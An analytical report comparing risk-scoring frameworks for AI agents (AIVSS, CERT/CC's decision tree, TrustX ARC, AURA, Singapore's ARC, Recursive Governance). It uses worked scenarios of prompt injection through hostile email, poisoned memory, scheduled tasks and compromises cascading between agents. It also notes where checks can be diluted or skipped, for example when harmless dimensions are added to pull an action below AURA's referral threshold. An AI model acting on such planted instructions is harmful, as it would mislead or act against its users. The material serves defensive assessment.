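For example, an agent with all ten factors at 0.5 has a factor sum of 5. An agent with Autonomy, Tools, Language, Context and Persistence at 1 and the other five at 0 has the same sum. Both therefore get the same score for the same flaw, even though the first agent is limited in every respect and the second can read a hostile message, store it and later act on it with powerful tools and no approval.

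CVSS scores are ordinal too. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* says this is why its tool for ranking AI systems by their AIVSS factors sorts and groups results instead of doing arithmetic with them.

OWASP warns that the difference in real harm between scores of 5.0 and 6.0 isn't the same as between 9.0 and 10.0. It tells assessors not to average scores and to go by the severity band, so that 9.4 and 9.7 count as equally urgent. This is good advice for reading a score, but the formula still does arithmetic on ordinal ratings.

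An assessor who follows the advice will also treat the agent with memory and the one without as equally urgent, because the drop from 8.9 to 8.4 in the database example stays within the High band.

Near a boundary, by contrast, a small difference in judgement can change the severity rating. Half a point more on any factor would raise the database example to 9.1, which is Critical. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw would change T from 0.97 to 1 and raise the score to 9.0, which is also Critical. An organisation that fixes Critical findings first could move this one to the front of the queue because an assessor rated Identity 0.5 instead of 0.

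The severity bands also separate the ten examples less well after the uplift. By base score, three are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. If real findings followed this pattern, an organisation would have to look at the base scores and factor ratings to decide which to address first.

### Mitigation and the floor

The mitigation factor can lower a score by more than the uplift raised it. With strong mitigation, no score can exceed 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so every flaw is rated Medium or Low. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical.

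OWASP calls the CVSS base score the "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation lowers the AIVSS score below that floor for every flaw with a base score above 6.7. In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker makes an agent infect internal systems with harmful code. The flaw has a base score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. Strong mitigation would lower the AIVSS score to 6.6, two severity bands below the flaw's CVSS rating.

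A score below the base can be legitimate, since the environmental metrics in CVSS can also lower a score. But those adjustments depend on what a protective measure does. AIVSS instead takes a third off the score for every measure that qualifies as strong, whether it stops nearly every attack or only just meets the standard.

OWASP sets the minimum for M at 0.67 on the grounds that no mitigation can fully remove the risk that agentic factors contribute. But the formula applies the reduction to the whole score, including the CVSS part. Applying M only to the uplift would keep the score from falling below the CVSS part, and would give 7.8 for the database example with strong mitigation. However, it would barely lower the scores of severe flaws, even with very good protection, so it isn't clearly better.

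OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well mitigations work in practice. To qualify for it, mitigations must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. Researchers have broken so many defences against prompt injection that few assistants would meet this standard today. The cap will therefore matter mostly if vendors apply the standard generously to their own products.

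The same safeguard can also lower the score twice. If a company requires a person to approve every action, Autonomy in the database example falls from 1 to 0 and the score falls to 8.4. If the company also claims the approval step as a mitigation, the score would fall further, to 7.0 for partial mitigation or 5.7 for strong mitigation. The scoring instructions don't specify whether an assessor may count it both ways.

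### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5 used a simpler formula, with T at 0.97 by default:

Score = (B + F) ÷ 2 × T

OWASP chose this average to give the flaw and the agent equal weight. The database example had the same base of 5.8 but a factor sum of 6.0, and scored 5.7 (Medium). Most of the later rise to 8.9 comes from the new formula, since the old formula would have given only 6.5 with the new ratings.

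Under the old formula, a low agent factor sum could make a severe flaw look moderate. The compromised library had a CVSS base score of 9.3, but the agent's factor sum was 1.0 and the final score was 5.0. OWASP defended this result by arguing that the agent's abilities barely amplified the initial compromise, but an organisation that saw only the 5.0 might have postponed fixing a flaw that gave attackers complete control of a computer. In version 0.8, the same example scores 9.7. The new formula's main advantage is that no score can fall below its CVSS base without a claim of mitigation.

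In version 0.5, a full point for memory was worth 0.485 whatever the base score (B). In version 0.8, it is worth 0.097 × (10 − B), which equals 0.485 at a base score of 5. Memory therefore has more weight than before for flaws with a base score below 5 and less for those above 5.

In the older version, OWASP also suggested reporting the optional CVSS metric Recovery alongside the score to describe how hard it would be to clean a poisoned memory. Recovery wouldn't have changed the score, but readers would have learned something from it that Persistence doesn't cover. The scoring instructions for version 0.8 leave this suggestion out.

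### Would two assessors agree?

OWASP chose the three-point scale partly to make ratings repeatable. Comparing the scoring system's two versions gives a rough check of repeatability, because they score largely the same ten scenarios and share nine of the ten factors (version 0.8 replaced goal-driven planning with Language). The versions differ on 40 of the 90 comparable ratings.

In the database scenario, the ratings for Opacity, Identity, Multi-agent and Self-modification changed. In the changed-goals scenario, the rating for memory went from 0 to 1, even though both versions describe a long-running assistant. In version 0.8, that rating alone determines whether the score is Medium or High.

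The same project produced both sets of ratings, so this comparison doesn't test agreement between independent assessors. The project also reworded some scenarios and may have had good reasons for changing its ratings. But if the people who designed the factors changed 44% of their ratings, assessors at different companies are unlikely to agree closely without more detailed guidance.

In seven of the ten examples in version 0.5, the printed factor sum is higher than the total of the listed ratings. The database example's ratings add up to 5.5, but the printed sum is 6.0. OWASP wrote that it had adjusted the values to align with a specified risk ranking, which may explain the differences. All ten sums in version 0.8 are correct.

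OWASP also surveyed contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of its ten risk categories. They rated access control violations the most severe and put memory manipulation in the upper middle. The average ratings of the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, and OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected. But averages also bunch together when respondents disagree and their answers cancel out. The respondents compared broad categories and didn't score a particular agent, so the survey provides little evidence about whether two assessors would put the same assistant in the same band.

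### A decision tree instead of a formula

OWASP is also working with partners on an approach without arithmetic. It uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which the answers to a few questions lead directly to a decision about how soon to act. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* contains a draft of the decision tree, still unfinished in January 2026, which asks three questions:

- **Exploitation:** Is there no known exploit, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
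- **Agentic impact level:** Is the agent a copilot, whose actions are heavily constrained and need human oversight, a specialist with significant autonomy in a defined domain, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy that can direct other systems?
- **Systemic impact:** Would a compromise be contained, affect a major business function, or threaten the whole organisation or public safety?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Defer" and "scheduled" are the least urgent, "out-of-cycle" means acting before the next regular round of fixes, and "immediate" is the most urgent.

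| Exploitation | Agent | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public proof of concept | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
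| Public proof of concept | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Autonomy matters more here than in the formula, where it is one of ten factors. If a flaw has a public proof of concept and could affect a major business function, greater autonomy can move it from scheduled to out-of-cycle. The reason for the decision is also easy to see, and an organisation that disagrees with a row can dispute it without reconsidering a whole formula.

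Memory has a smaller part, appearing only indirectly in the remark that a specialist may learn from interactions. CERT/CC recommends working out the agent's level from supporting tables instead of choosing it directly, and this may bring in more detail. None of the three main questions covers how long a compromise would last or whether the agent runs on a schedule.

Researchers have published working attacks on personal assistants that a hostile email can compromise, so the second group of rows applies unless attackers are known to be using the flaw. CERT/CC classes damage limited to one user's data as contained. The outcome is then "scheduled" for both a copilot and a specialist, so adding memory doesn't change it unless the assessor decides that memory makes the assistant a prime mover. The tree is also written from an organisation's point of view, so the theft of one person's entire mailbox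 may count as contained.

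## How do frameworks that place a whole agent in a risk tier treat standing capabilities?

AIVSS and the CERT/CC decision tree both start from a known flaw. A company that wants to give its staff an assistant with memory and scheduled tasks usually has no such flaw to score, but it still has to decide whether to allow the assistant, who must approve it and what protections it needs.

Several frameworks rate the agent itself. TrustX ARC puts the agent in one of three tiers, and AURA scores each action the agent might take. A framework from the Singapore government lists possible risks, and its users decide which ones matter for a given agent.

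### Scoring an agent before anyone finds a flaw

The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* blames most governance failures on organisations deploying an agent first and reviewing it months later. By then the agent has gained permissions and connections that are hard to take away, and the review tends to approve whatever exists. Singapore's national framework for agents also makes risk assessment the first step in deciding whether a use is suitable. It names memory poisoning as a common threat, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

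Standing capabilities suit this kind of early assessment because an assessor can tell from an agent's settings whether it has memory or can run on a schedule, without knowing how an attacker would get in. No current model reliably resists prompt injection, so it makes sense to ask what a compromised agent could do before anyone has demonstrated a specific attack.

The Institute also wants organisations to reclassify an agent when its capabilities change, instead of on fixed dates. It warns that small changes, such as dropping a confirmation step or connecting one more service, can add up to a very different system. Schedules make this rule hard to follow because a user can create one with a single request. An agent's tier may be out of date on the first day of use unless the organisation scores the agent as if users had already scheduled some tasks.

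### The twelve dimensions of TrustX ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes the Responsible AI Institute's method. The assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions. The last two columns of the table apply the rubric to two invented assistants. The writing helper drafts text on request and remembers the user's preferred style. The mail agent has long-term memory, reads and answers email every hour, and needs no approval.

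| Dimension | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Writing helper | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 | 3 |
| Decision Scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal Coupling | Independent actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action Authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 1 | 2 |
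| System Reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems | 1 | 3 |
| Blast Radius | One user | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 3 |
| Control Authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
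| Data Sensitivity | Public data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated or critical data | 1 | 2 |
| Aggregation Risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 3 | 3 |
| Data Egress Paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths or several tools | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | | | | **1.33** | **2.25** |

Long-term memory scores 3 points under Persistence by definition, and another 3 under Aggregation Risk if the assessor decides that notes collected over many sessions count as harm through accumulation.

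None of the twelve dimensions covers whether the agent reads text from strangers. System Reach comes closest, but it measures which systems the agent can access, not who can give it text to read. Data Egress Paths covers how information leaves, but no dimension covers how hostile instructions enter. An assistant that remembers only what its owner types therefore gets the same Persistence score as one that takes notes from incoming email, although a stranger can poison only the second assistant's memory by sending a message.

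The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, which Liu and colleagues take from earlier work by Feng and colleagues. Each level has the name of the role that remains for the user:

1. **Operator:** the user directs every action.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and act together.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only for permission in specified risky situations.
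5. **Observer:** the agent acts on its own and the user can only watch.

### How one score of 3 decides the tier

The twelve scores and the autonomy level then produce a tier:

- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at level 5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline agent from Low to Medium.
- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

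Both invented assistants fall in the High tier. The mail agent would be there even without memory, because four dimensions unrelated to memory also score 3. The writing helper is there only because it remembers how its user likes to write.

Liu and colleagues chose this rule because averaging can hide a serious risk. Their example is a decision support system that only gives advice but works with regulated data, such as medical or financial records. It scores 3 for Data Sensitivity and averages 1.42, so a plain average with a threshold of 1.5 would put it in the Low tier. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

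They also say that the average separates Medium agents from Low ones, but under the rule as written, it never affects the tier. The average can reach 1.5 only if a dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes the agent Medium.

Twelve dimensions with three possible scores allow 531,441 combinations. Ignoring the autonomy level, 527,345 of them (99.2%) are High, 4,095 are Medium and one is Low. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of agents rated High can differ from 99.2%. Memory within a session scores 2, so any chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation is at least Medium. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low.

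If every assistant with long-term memory is rated High, the tier no longer separates the riskier ones from the safer ones. High-tier controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and may include board approval. A company with fifty such assistants would have to apply these controls to its writing helper as well as its mail agent, or get used to treating High as routine. The Responsible AI Institute itself lists over-controlling low-risk systems among the failures that classification should prevent.

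Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They mention that the UK's National Health Service introduced voice software despite its high-risk features, and that the software now saves clinicians time. They reply that flagging a risky property early lets developers build protections around it, which helps the product last.

That reply is convincing for a property that is dangerous by itself, such as the authority to make irreversible payments. It is weaker for Persistence, where a score of 3 means only that long-term memory exists. A stored note does serious harm when hostile text can get into the store and the agent can act on it, but the rule considers each dimension separately. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead calculates its score by multiplying impact by autonomy, so a wide range of tools can never by itself lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

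The framework records some of the detail that the tier leaves out. The Institute's classification report lists which dimensions determined the tier, so a reader can see that memory alone put the writing helper in the High tier. A separate checklist, with items such as financial transactions and links to external systems, helps select the recommended controls. An organisation that sorts its agents by tier alone won't see this information.

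### Where schedules and autonomy levels enter the tier

TrustX ARC has no dimension for schedules. An unattended run has no real-time oversight, so an assessor could reasonably raise Autonomy to 3, which puts the agent in the High tier. A schedule can also affect Temporal Coupling, which measures how risk compounds over time. A daily summary that starts fresh each time looks like an independent action, which scores 1. If each run reads notes that earlier runs wrote, the assessor might treat the task as a feedback loop and score it 3. The rubric can therefore reflect a schedule, but not how often the task runs.

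The autonomy level adds little to the twelve dimensions. A level 5 agent has no real-time oversight, so it should already score 3 for Autonomy, which puts it in the High tier. A person can normally step in while a level 3 or 4 agent is acting, so that agent scores 2 and is Medium. The level can change the tier only when the assessor gives an agent an autonomy level that doesn't match its Autonomy score.

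It can also be hard to choose a single level. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, many browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. This finding comes from the AI Agent Index (2025), for which seven experts annotated 30 agents using public information and correspondence with developers. The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters in TrustX ARC because level 5 is enough by itself to make an agent High.

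In a product such as Claude Cowork, the level depends on the approval mode the user selects. An assistant may also be at level 2 during a conversation and at level 5 during a scheduled run that night. An assessor who scores only the conversation will miss the unsupervised run. Scoring the least supervised mode that users can select would be safer, though it would put even more assistants in the High tier.

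*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures autonomy in a way that does account for how often a task runs. It counts the steps an agent takes between human checkpoints and uses this count as a multiplier on the probability of a harmful action. If a task takes ten steps per run and somebody reviews the results once a week, the agent takes 70 steps between checkpoints when the task runs daily and 1,680 when it runs hourly. Reviewing the results more often would also lower the count, whereas no change to the task itself would lower the rating in TrustX ARC.

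### AURA: one score for each action

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) gives individual actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, a gamma score from 0 to 100. A company can use the software before deployment, or an agent can call it while working to decide whether to go ahead with an action.

Each action gets a score s from 0 to 1 on each dimension of risk, in each context that applies. A context is a circumstance that affects the action, such as an untrusted website. Within a dimension, p is the share of weight that each context gets, and these shares add up to 1. Each dimension also has its own weight, u. The raw score adds up the contexts within each dimension and then the dimensions:

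γ = Σ u × (Σ p × s)

The inner sum runs over contexts and the outer sum over dimensions. Dividing by the total weight U puts the result on the common scale:

Normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ U

Suppose an assistant on a scheduled run is about to save a note based on a stranger's email. The scores and weights below are invented, and the two contexts count equally.

| Dimension | Weight | Text comes from a stranger | Nobody is present | Average |
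|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

γ = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5

Normalised γ = 100 × 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample bands in which the software approves actions that score below 30, applies protections to those between 30 and 60, and refers those at 60 or above to a person. This action would therefore wait until the user woke up. If the user were present, only the first context would apply, so the score would be 50 and a confirmation request might be enough.

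AURA can reflect an unattended run this way if the assessor or the software includes it as a context. The assessment can include autonomy through contexts or as a separate dimension. In the paper's sample case, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form with personal data. Consent scores 0.80, Autonomy 0.72 and Reversibility 0.55, and the gamma score is 58. The agent has to confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity before submitting the form.

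The score is a weighted average, so it has the weakness that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the assessor of the planted note adds four more dimensions, each with a weight of 1 and a score of 0.1, γ rises to 2.9 and U to 8. The normalised score falls from 62.5 to about 36, and the software no longer refers the action to a person, even though the action is the same.

AURA also has a concentration coefficient, which helps with this problem by measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. It is 200 times the weighted standard deviation of the scores. In the example, it rises from about 47 to 62 when the four harmless dimensions are added. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high. That review would catch the lack of consent, but only if somebody checks the spread as well as the band.

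Persistence isn't among the core dimensions collected from 11 governance frameworks, where accountability, transparency, fairness and privacy are the most common. An organisation can add it. A suggested example weighting gives 50% to core dimensions, 40% to dimensions specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action. If Persistence were the only action-specific dimension, moving it from 0 to 1 would add 10 points to the gamma score.

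Because AURA scores one action at a time, it also separates the memory write from its later effect and can miss the same delayed attacks as tests that judge each step alone. The web agent's dimensions include cascading impact, which could link the two steps, but only if the scorer foresees how the assistant will use the note.

Repeated actions create another gap. To save time, AURA stores its past assessments and reuses the old score when an action exactly matches an earlier one. It would assess a scheduled action that is the same every day only once, then reuse that score for later runs. If a user keeps approving sign-ups, AURA can also learn to let similar low-risk ones proceed without asking.

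AURA's own memory is a standing capability, and a false entry there could weaken a safeguard for as long as it remained. People can inspect, edit and delete the entries. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that making the memory work well with hostile data is an open problem.

### A list of risks instead of a tier

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, first released the Agentic Risk and Capability framework (also abbreviated to ARC, but unconnected with TrustX) in July 2025. The framework produces a list of risks that need protective measures and gives the agent no overall score.

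*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) traces an agent's risks to three sources. The first is the agent's components, which are the language model, tools, instructions and memory. The second is the system's design, such as its access controls and monitoring. The third is the agent's capabilities, meaning things it can do autonomously, such as running code or making payments.

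GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* treats memory as something all agents have, so its entry on poisoned memory applies to every agent, though the rating varies. An organisation using the framework rates the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and sets a minimum for both ratings. Only risks that reach both minimums require protective measures.

The paper's worked example is an agent that searches the web and writes research reports for a company that only has to address risks scoring at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so the company has to address it. Poisoned memory scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, so the company doesn't have to address it. Its likelihood is low because only the system's owner can change the memory and most tasks consist of a single request.

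These are good reasons, and neither AIVSS nor TrustX ARC accounts for them in its memory rating. If the same agent started taking its own notes from web pages, neither reason would apply. An assessor familiar with the measured success rates of memory attacks might then raise the likelihood to 4, and the risk would return to the list. The framework can therefore distinguish a protected memory from an exposed one, as long as the assessor knows how the memory works.

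A drawback of the double minimum is that this company would also drop a risk with a catastrophic impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, but keep a moderate one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The Gemini study's risk table handles this better, since a critical impact keeps a threat at Medium or above unless it is very unlikely.

For poisoned memory, Khoo and colleagues list three protective measures in order of priority:

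1. Restrict which kinds of information the agent may store.
2. Filter memory writes for known unsafe content.
3. Log every change to memory together with its source.

The log is a best practice for high-risk systems, which is the lowest priority. It may deserve a higher one, since a record of sources could help trace the harmless-looking entries that filters miss.

Another entry covers feedback loops and runaway behaviour, in which agents keep reinforcing each other's decisions or errors without effective human intervention. The framework's measures against spreading failures include continuous monitoring and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a failure from passing to other agents. The entry describes several agents, so it only loosely fits one assistant whose scheduled task keeps restoring a hostile note. The worked example never rates the feedback-loop risk. Where that rating should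 appear, the appendix rates the risk of missing records of the agent's decisions, which it rates again further down with a different impact.

GovTech's list of capabilities has no entry for schedules. A team could add one, because GovTech describes the list as a reference to adapt, not a set of requirements. A developer using the list as it stands would have to think of schedules unprompted. Khoo and colleagues also leave risks that arise from two capabilities together to a final check of the risk that remains after the protections are in place.

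GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* treats autonomy as a yes-or-no condition. For example, a system that autonomously sends emails to other people counts as having the capability for official communication. If one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system counts as having it. An assistant that sends emails unsupervised only during its nightly run would therefore count as fully capable, which is a sensible way to treat a schedule.

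### Who assigns the values, and has anyone checked them?

Users of TrustX ARC assign the scores themselves, and Liu and colleagues name subjectivity as a main limitation. Their own scores for transaction agents show the problem. They say these agents keep account history across sessions, which the rubric counts as long-term memory worth 3 points, but they score Persistence at 2. They also score Action Authority at 1, which is for systems that only read or advise, although the agents make purchases and payments. Correcting either score to match the rubric would move these agents from Medium to High.

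Under a single-3 rule, one such disagreement can change the tier. Assessors may still agree on the tier more often than on individual scores, because an agent with several 3s stays High even if they disagree about one of them. That agreement would be weak evidence that they understood the agent well.

In AURA, a language model proposes the dimensions and scores, and people can review them, particularly when the software detects uncertainty. Satta Chiris and Mishra note that language models can give different answers when the same statement is reworded, and that they can't reliably evaluate risk alone in most contexts. The paper describes benefits in its sample case but reports no measurements of how accurate or repeatable the scores are.

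Under GovTech's framework, developers assign the ratings and a central team checks them. Khoo and colleagues state that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically. In a worked example, they also say that 48 risks apply to a hypothetical coding agent, but their list has only 46.

The closest thing to a test is Foo, Khoo and Lee's (2025) small pilot of *ARCvisor*, a tool that uses a language model to suggest impact and likelihood ratings for people to edit. Staff at their own organisation rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 and agreed that it more than halved assessment time. One participant reported that it had missed a capability.

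These are opinions about the tool's suggestions. Nobody compared the ratings with later incidents or had two people assess the same agent independently. If two people agreed after using the tool, it could be because they started from the same suggestion, so a fair test would have them rate the agent before seeing the tool's suggestion.

Organisations are adopting the frameworks anyway. Singapore's national framework refers to GovTech's for sample protective measures, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026) lists U.S. Bank and NatWest as founding members of a programme that uses the twelve dimensions and plans to test agents before banks deploy them. The programme publishes its scoring logic, so outsiders could check whether independent assessors reach the same tier, but no such comparison appears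 to have been published yet for any of the three frameworks.

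## Can a score show how far one compromise spreads?

AIVSS scores one flaw and TrustX ARC classifies one agent, but a hostile email may affect more than the assistant that read it. Security specialists call it a cascade when one compromise spreads to other sessions, tools, agents, users or systems. The term covers two processes that a score has to record differently.

### Spread over time and spread between systems

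Suppose an assistant saves a note from a hostile email. A week later, the note leads the assistant to create a scheduled task that sends the user a misleading message every morning. The compromise has spread over time, from note to task to message, but it still involves only one assistant and one user, and cleaning up that assistant can end it.

Suppose the morning message also goes to a colleague, whose assistant reads it and saves a note. That second assistant, which has a different owner and different permissions, is now compromised too, so cleaning up the first one no longer ends the attack.

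The longer a compromise lasts in one assistant, the more likely it is to spread to another. If each daily message independently has a 5% chance of planting a note in the colleague's assistant, the chance that at least one of 30 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

A compromise can also spread between users of a single agent. If a team shares an assistant and its memory, a record that one person poisons can mislead everyone else.

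### Where OWASP's Top 10 draws the line

In December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is separate from the list of ten core risks that AIVSS scores. OWASP's announcement (2025) associates memory and context poisoning (ASI06) with changes in behaviour long after the original interaction, and cascading failures (ASI08) with false signals that do increasing damage as they pass through automated pipelines. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* similarly defines memory and context poisoning by its influence on an agent's future behaviour, and cascading failures by errors that pass between connected agents.

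Longer descriptions of ASI06 and ASI08 overlap, although these short ones suggest that ASI06 covers spread over time and ASI08 covers spread between agents. The security company Adversa AI quotes a definition of ASI08 that includes spread over time, since it concerns how faults spread and grow "across agents, sessions, or workflows". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes spread between agents in ASI06, which it describes as planting false knowledge or triggering risky behaviour "across sessions or agents".

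OWASP distinguishes the origin of a defect from its spread. According to Snyk's training page *Cascading Failures*, a problem limited to one compromised agent or input usually belongs under another entry, such as poisoned memory. ASI08, the entry for cascading failures, covers how the defect spreads and causes wider damage. SC Media reports that OWASP's symptoms of a cascade include rapid spread and spread from one customer's part of a shared service to another's.

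A planted note that affects only later answers from the same assistant therefore fits ASI06. If the assistant's messages also compromise a colleague's assistant, ASI06 describes the cause and ASI08 describes the spread. The chain from note to task to message is harder to classify because it crosses sessions but stays within one agent. Two teams could reasonably classify it differently, and a team that chooses ASI06 may never check what else the assistant can reach.

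### How AIVSS scores a cascade

In OWASP's worked example of cascading failures for AIVSS, an attacker sends a crafted message to a company's customer-facing agent. The agent passes it to other agents, which go into error states. Their data becomes unreliable and they stop working. The attack is complex because the message has to get past the first agent and still disrupt the later ones.

The CVSS base score is 7.1, which is High, and the ten agent factors add up to 8.0. AIVSS uses the factors to cover part of the gap between the base score and 10:

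Uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 2.25

Score = 7.1 + 2.25 = 9.35, which rounds to 9.4

The result is Critical. Multi-Agent, the factor for working with or depending on other agents, has the full rating of 1. Changing that rating to 0 lowers the factor sum to 7.0 and the score to 9.1, which is still Critical. Scores in the same band count as equally urgent, so the factor that deals most directly with other agents makes no practical difference here.

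A rating of 0 is artificial, since this attack can't happen without other agents. The score barely changes because the base score already includes most of the cascade through the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems. The example rates the loss of both integrity and availability in the downstream agents as High.

OWASP also says that the first agent isn't compromised and only passes on the message. If so, all the harm is downstream, and without it the base score would be 0. But the CVSS ratings also include a High loss of availability in the first agent, which contradicts that explanation. The example therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the 7.1 comes from the cascade.

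The CVSS metrics measure how badly an attack harms downstream systems, but not how many it harms. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker takes over an agent that coordinates all the others, and all three downstream impacts are rated High. An agent that could do equally serious damage to just one other system would get the same three ratings.

The number of agents affects the Multi-Agent rating, which is 0.5 for limited coordination with one or two known agents and 1 for complex orchestration. At a base score of 7.1, raising the rating from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.14 to the score, so an attack that can reach two hundred agents may score only that much higher than one that can reach two.

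### Is the cascade counted twice?

OWASP advises assessors to judge downstream impact by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated work and messages to other agents. The Multi-Agent factor then raises the score again for some of the same connections.

The overlap extends beyond that factor in the cascade example, where OWASP's reasons for nine of the ten ratings mention the downstream agents or the path between agents. Autonomy is 1 because downstream agents act on the message without human verification. Opacity is 1 because nobody can trace the chain of causes in real time. Self-modification is 0.5 because downstream agents may change how they retry failed work.

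A cascade that nobody can trace is harder to stop than one with good logs, even if both start with the same damage. The base score doesn't measure that difficulty, so Opacity adds information. Multi-Agent adds less, because an assessor has already considered the agent's connections when rating the downstream impact.

AIVSS can understate how far a compromise spreads over time. An isolated agent gets 0 for Multi-Agent, however many sessions its memory reaches. Its memory counts under Persistence, but that rating is the same whether a planted note affects one later session or a thousand. MemoryTrap reached every project on a developer's computer, but it could also get 0 for Multi-Agent because it needed only one assistant.

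The team assistant with a shared memory also gets 0, even if a poisoned record can mislead 200 people. The CVSS metrics for subsequent systems don't clearly capture this either, since the other users may all use the same system.

### Following a failure through a map of agents

*Recursive Governance* (July 2026) tries to represent the connections between agents. It adapts a practice of financial institutions, which keep an inventory of their models and rate the risk of each. In the proposed inventory, every agent is a point on a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool.

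Each agent first gets a score of its own, R, based on three numbers:

- **Impact (I)** runs from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for something like direct access to a trading system without human confirmation.
- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- **Tools (T)** adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data, 1 for one that reads external data, 2.5 for one that makes reversible changes and 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. The total can't exceed 20.

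R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 is in Tier 1, the riskiest. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and everything below that is Tier 3.

One of the paper's sample agents has 60 read-only tools, but its R is just 9.2 because T is capped. Tools can still change the tier of an agent near a boundary. Seven of the 17 sample agents would be one tier lower if their tool scores were 0.

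An agent has to pass behavioural tests before it can run outside development. If it fails, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. Agents that don't depend on it continue to run.

The system also raises dependent agents' scores by 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 points for each blocked one. These penalties show how deep in the cascade an agent is, but they don't affect the decision to block it, which depends only on the connections.

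### A chain of three agents

Suppose a company has a mail assistant that summarises suppliers' emails, a planning agent that turns the summaries into purchase requests, and a payment agent that pays for approved purchases. The mail assistant then fails a test. The ratings below are invented.

| Agent | I | A | T | Own score | Penalty | Combined score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 | Failed |
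| Planning agent | 6 | 3 | 5 | 12.8 | 15 | 27.8 | Blocked |
| Payment agent | 10 | 4 | 5 | 26.0 | 20 | 46.0 | Blocked |

The payment agent's penalty consists of 15 points for the failed mail assistant and 5 for the blocked planning agent. If the payment agent had failed instead, the other two would have kept running, because neither uses its output.

The combined score of 46 is above the maximum of 38 for an agent's own score, so it can't be read on the same scale. The penalty also ignores how much harm the compromise could do at each point. A harmless status display in the payment agent's place would get the same 20 points. A reader also needs the agent's own score to see whether it or the penalty matters more.

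A more serious weakness is that an agent's tier depends only on its own impact, not on the impact of the agents that rely on it. In this chain, the mail assistant is in Tier 3. *Recursive Governance* requires prompt injection tests for Tier 1 agents, but only checks on the distribution of outputs for Tier 3. The assistant that reads strangers' emails might never be tested for the attack most likely to reach it, and the graph can't pass on a warning about a failure nobody has detected. An organisation could fix this by giving each agent a tier at least as strict as that of the riskiest agent that depends on it.

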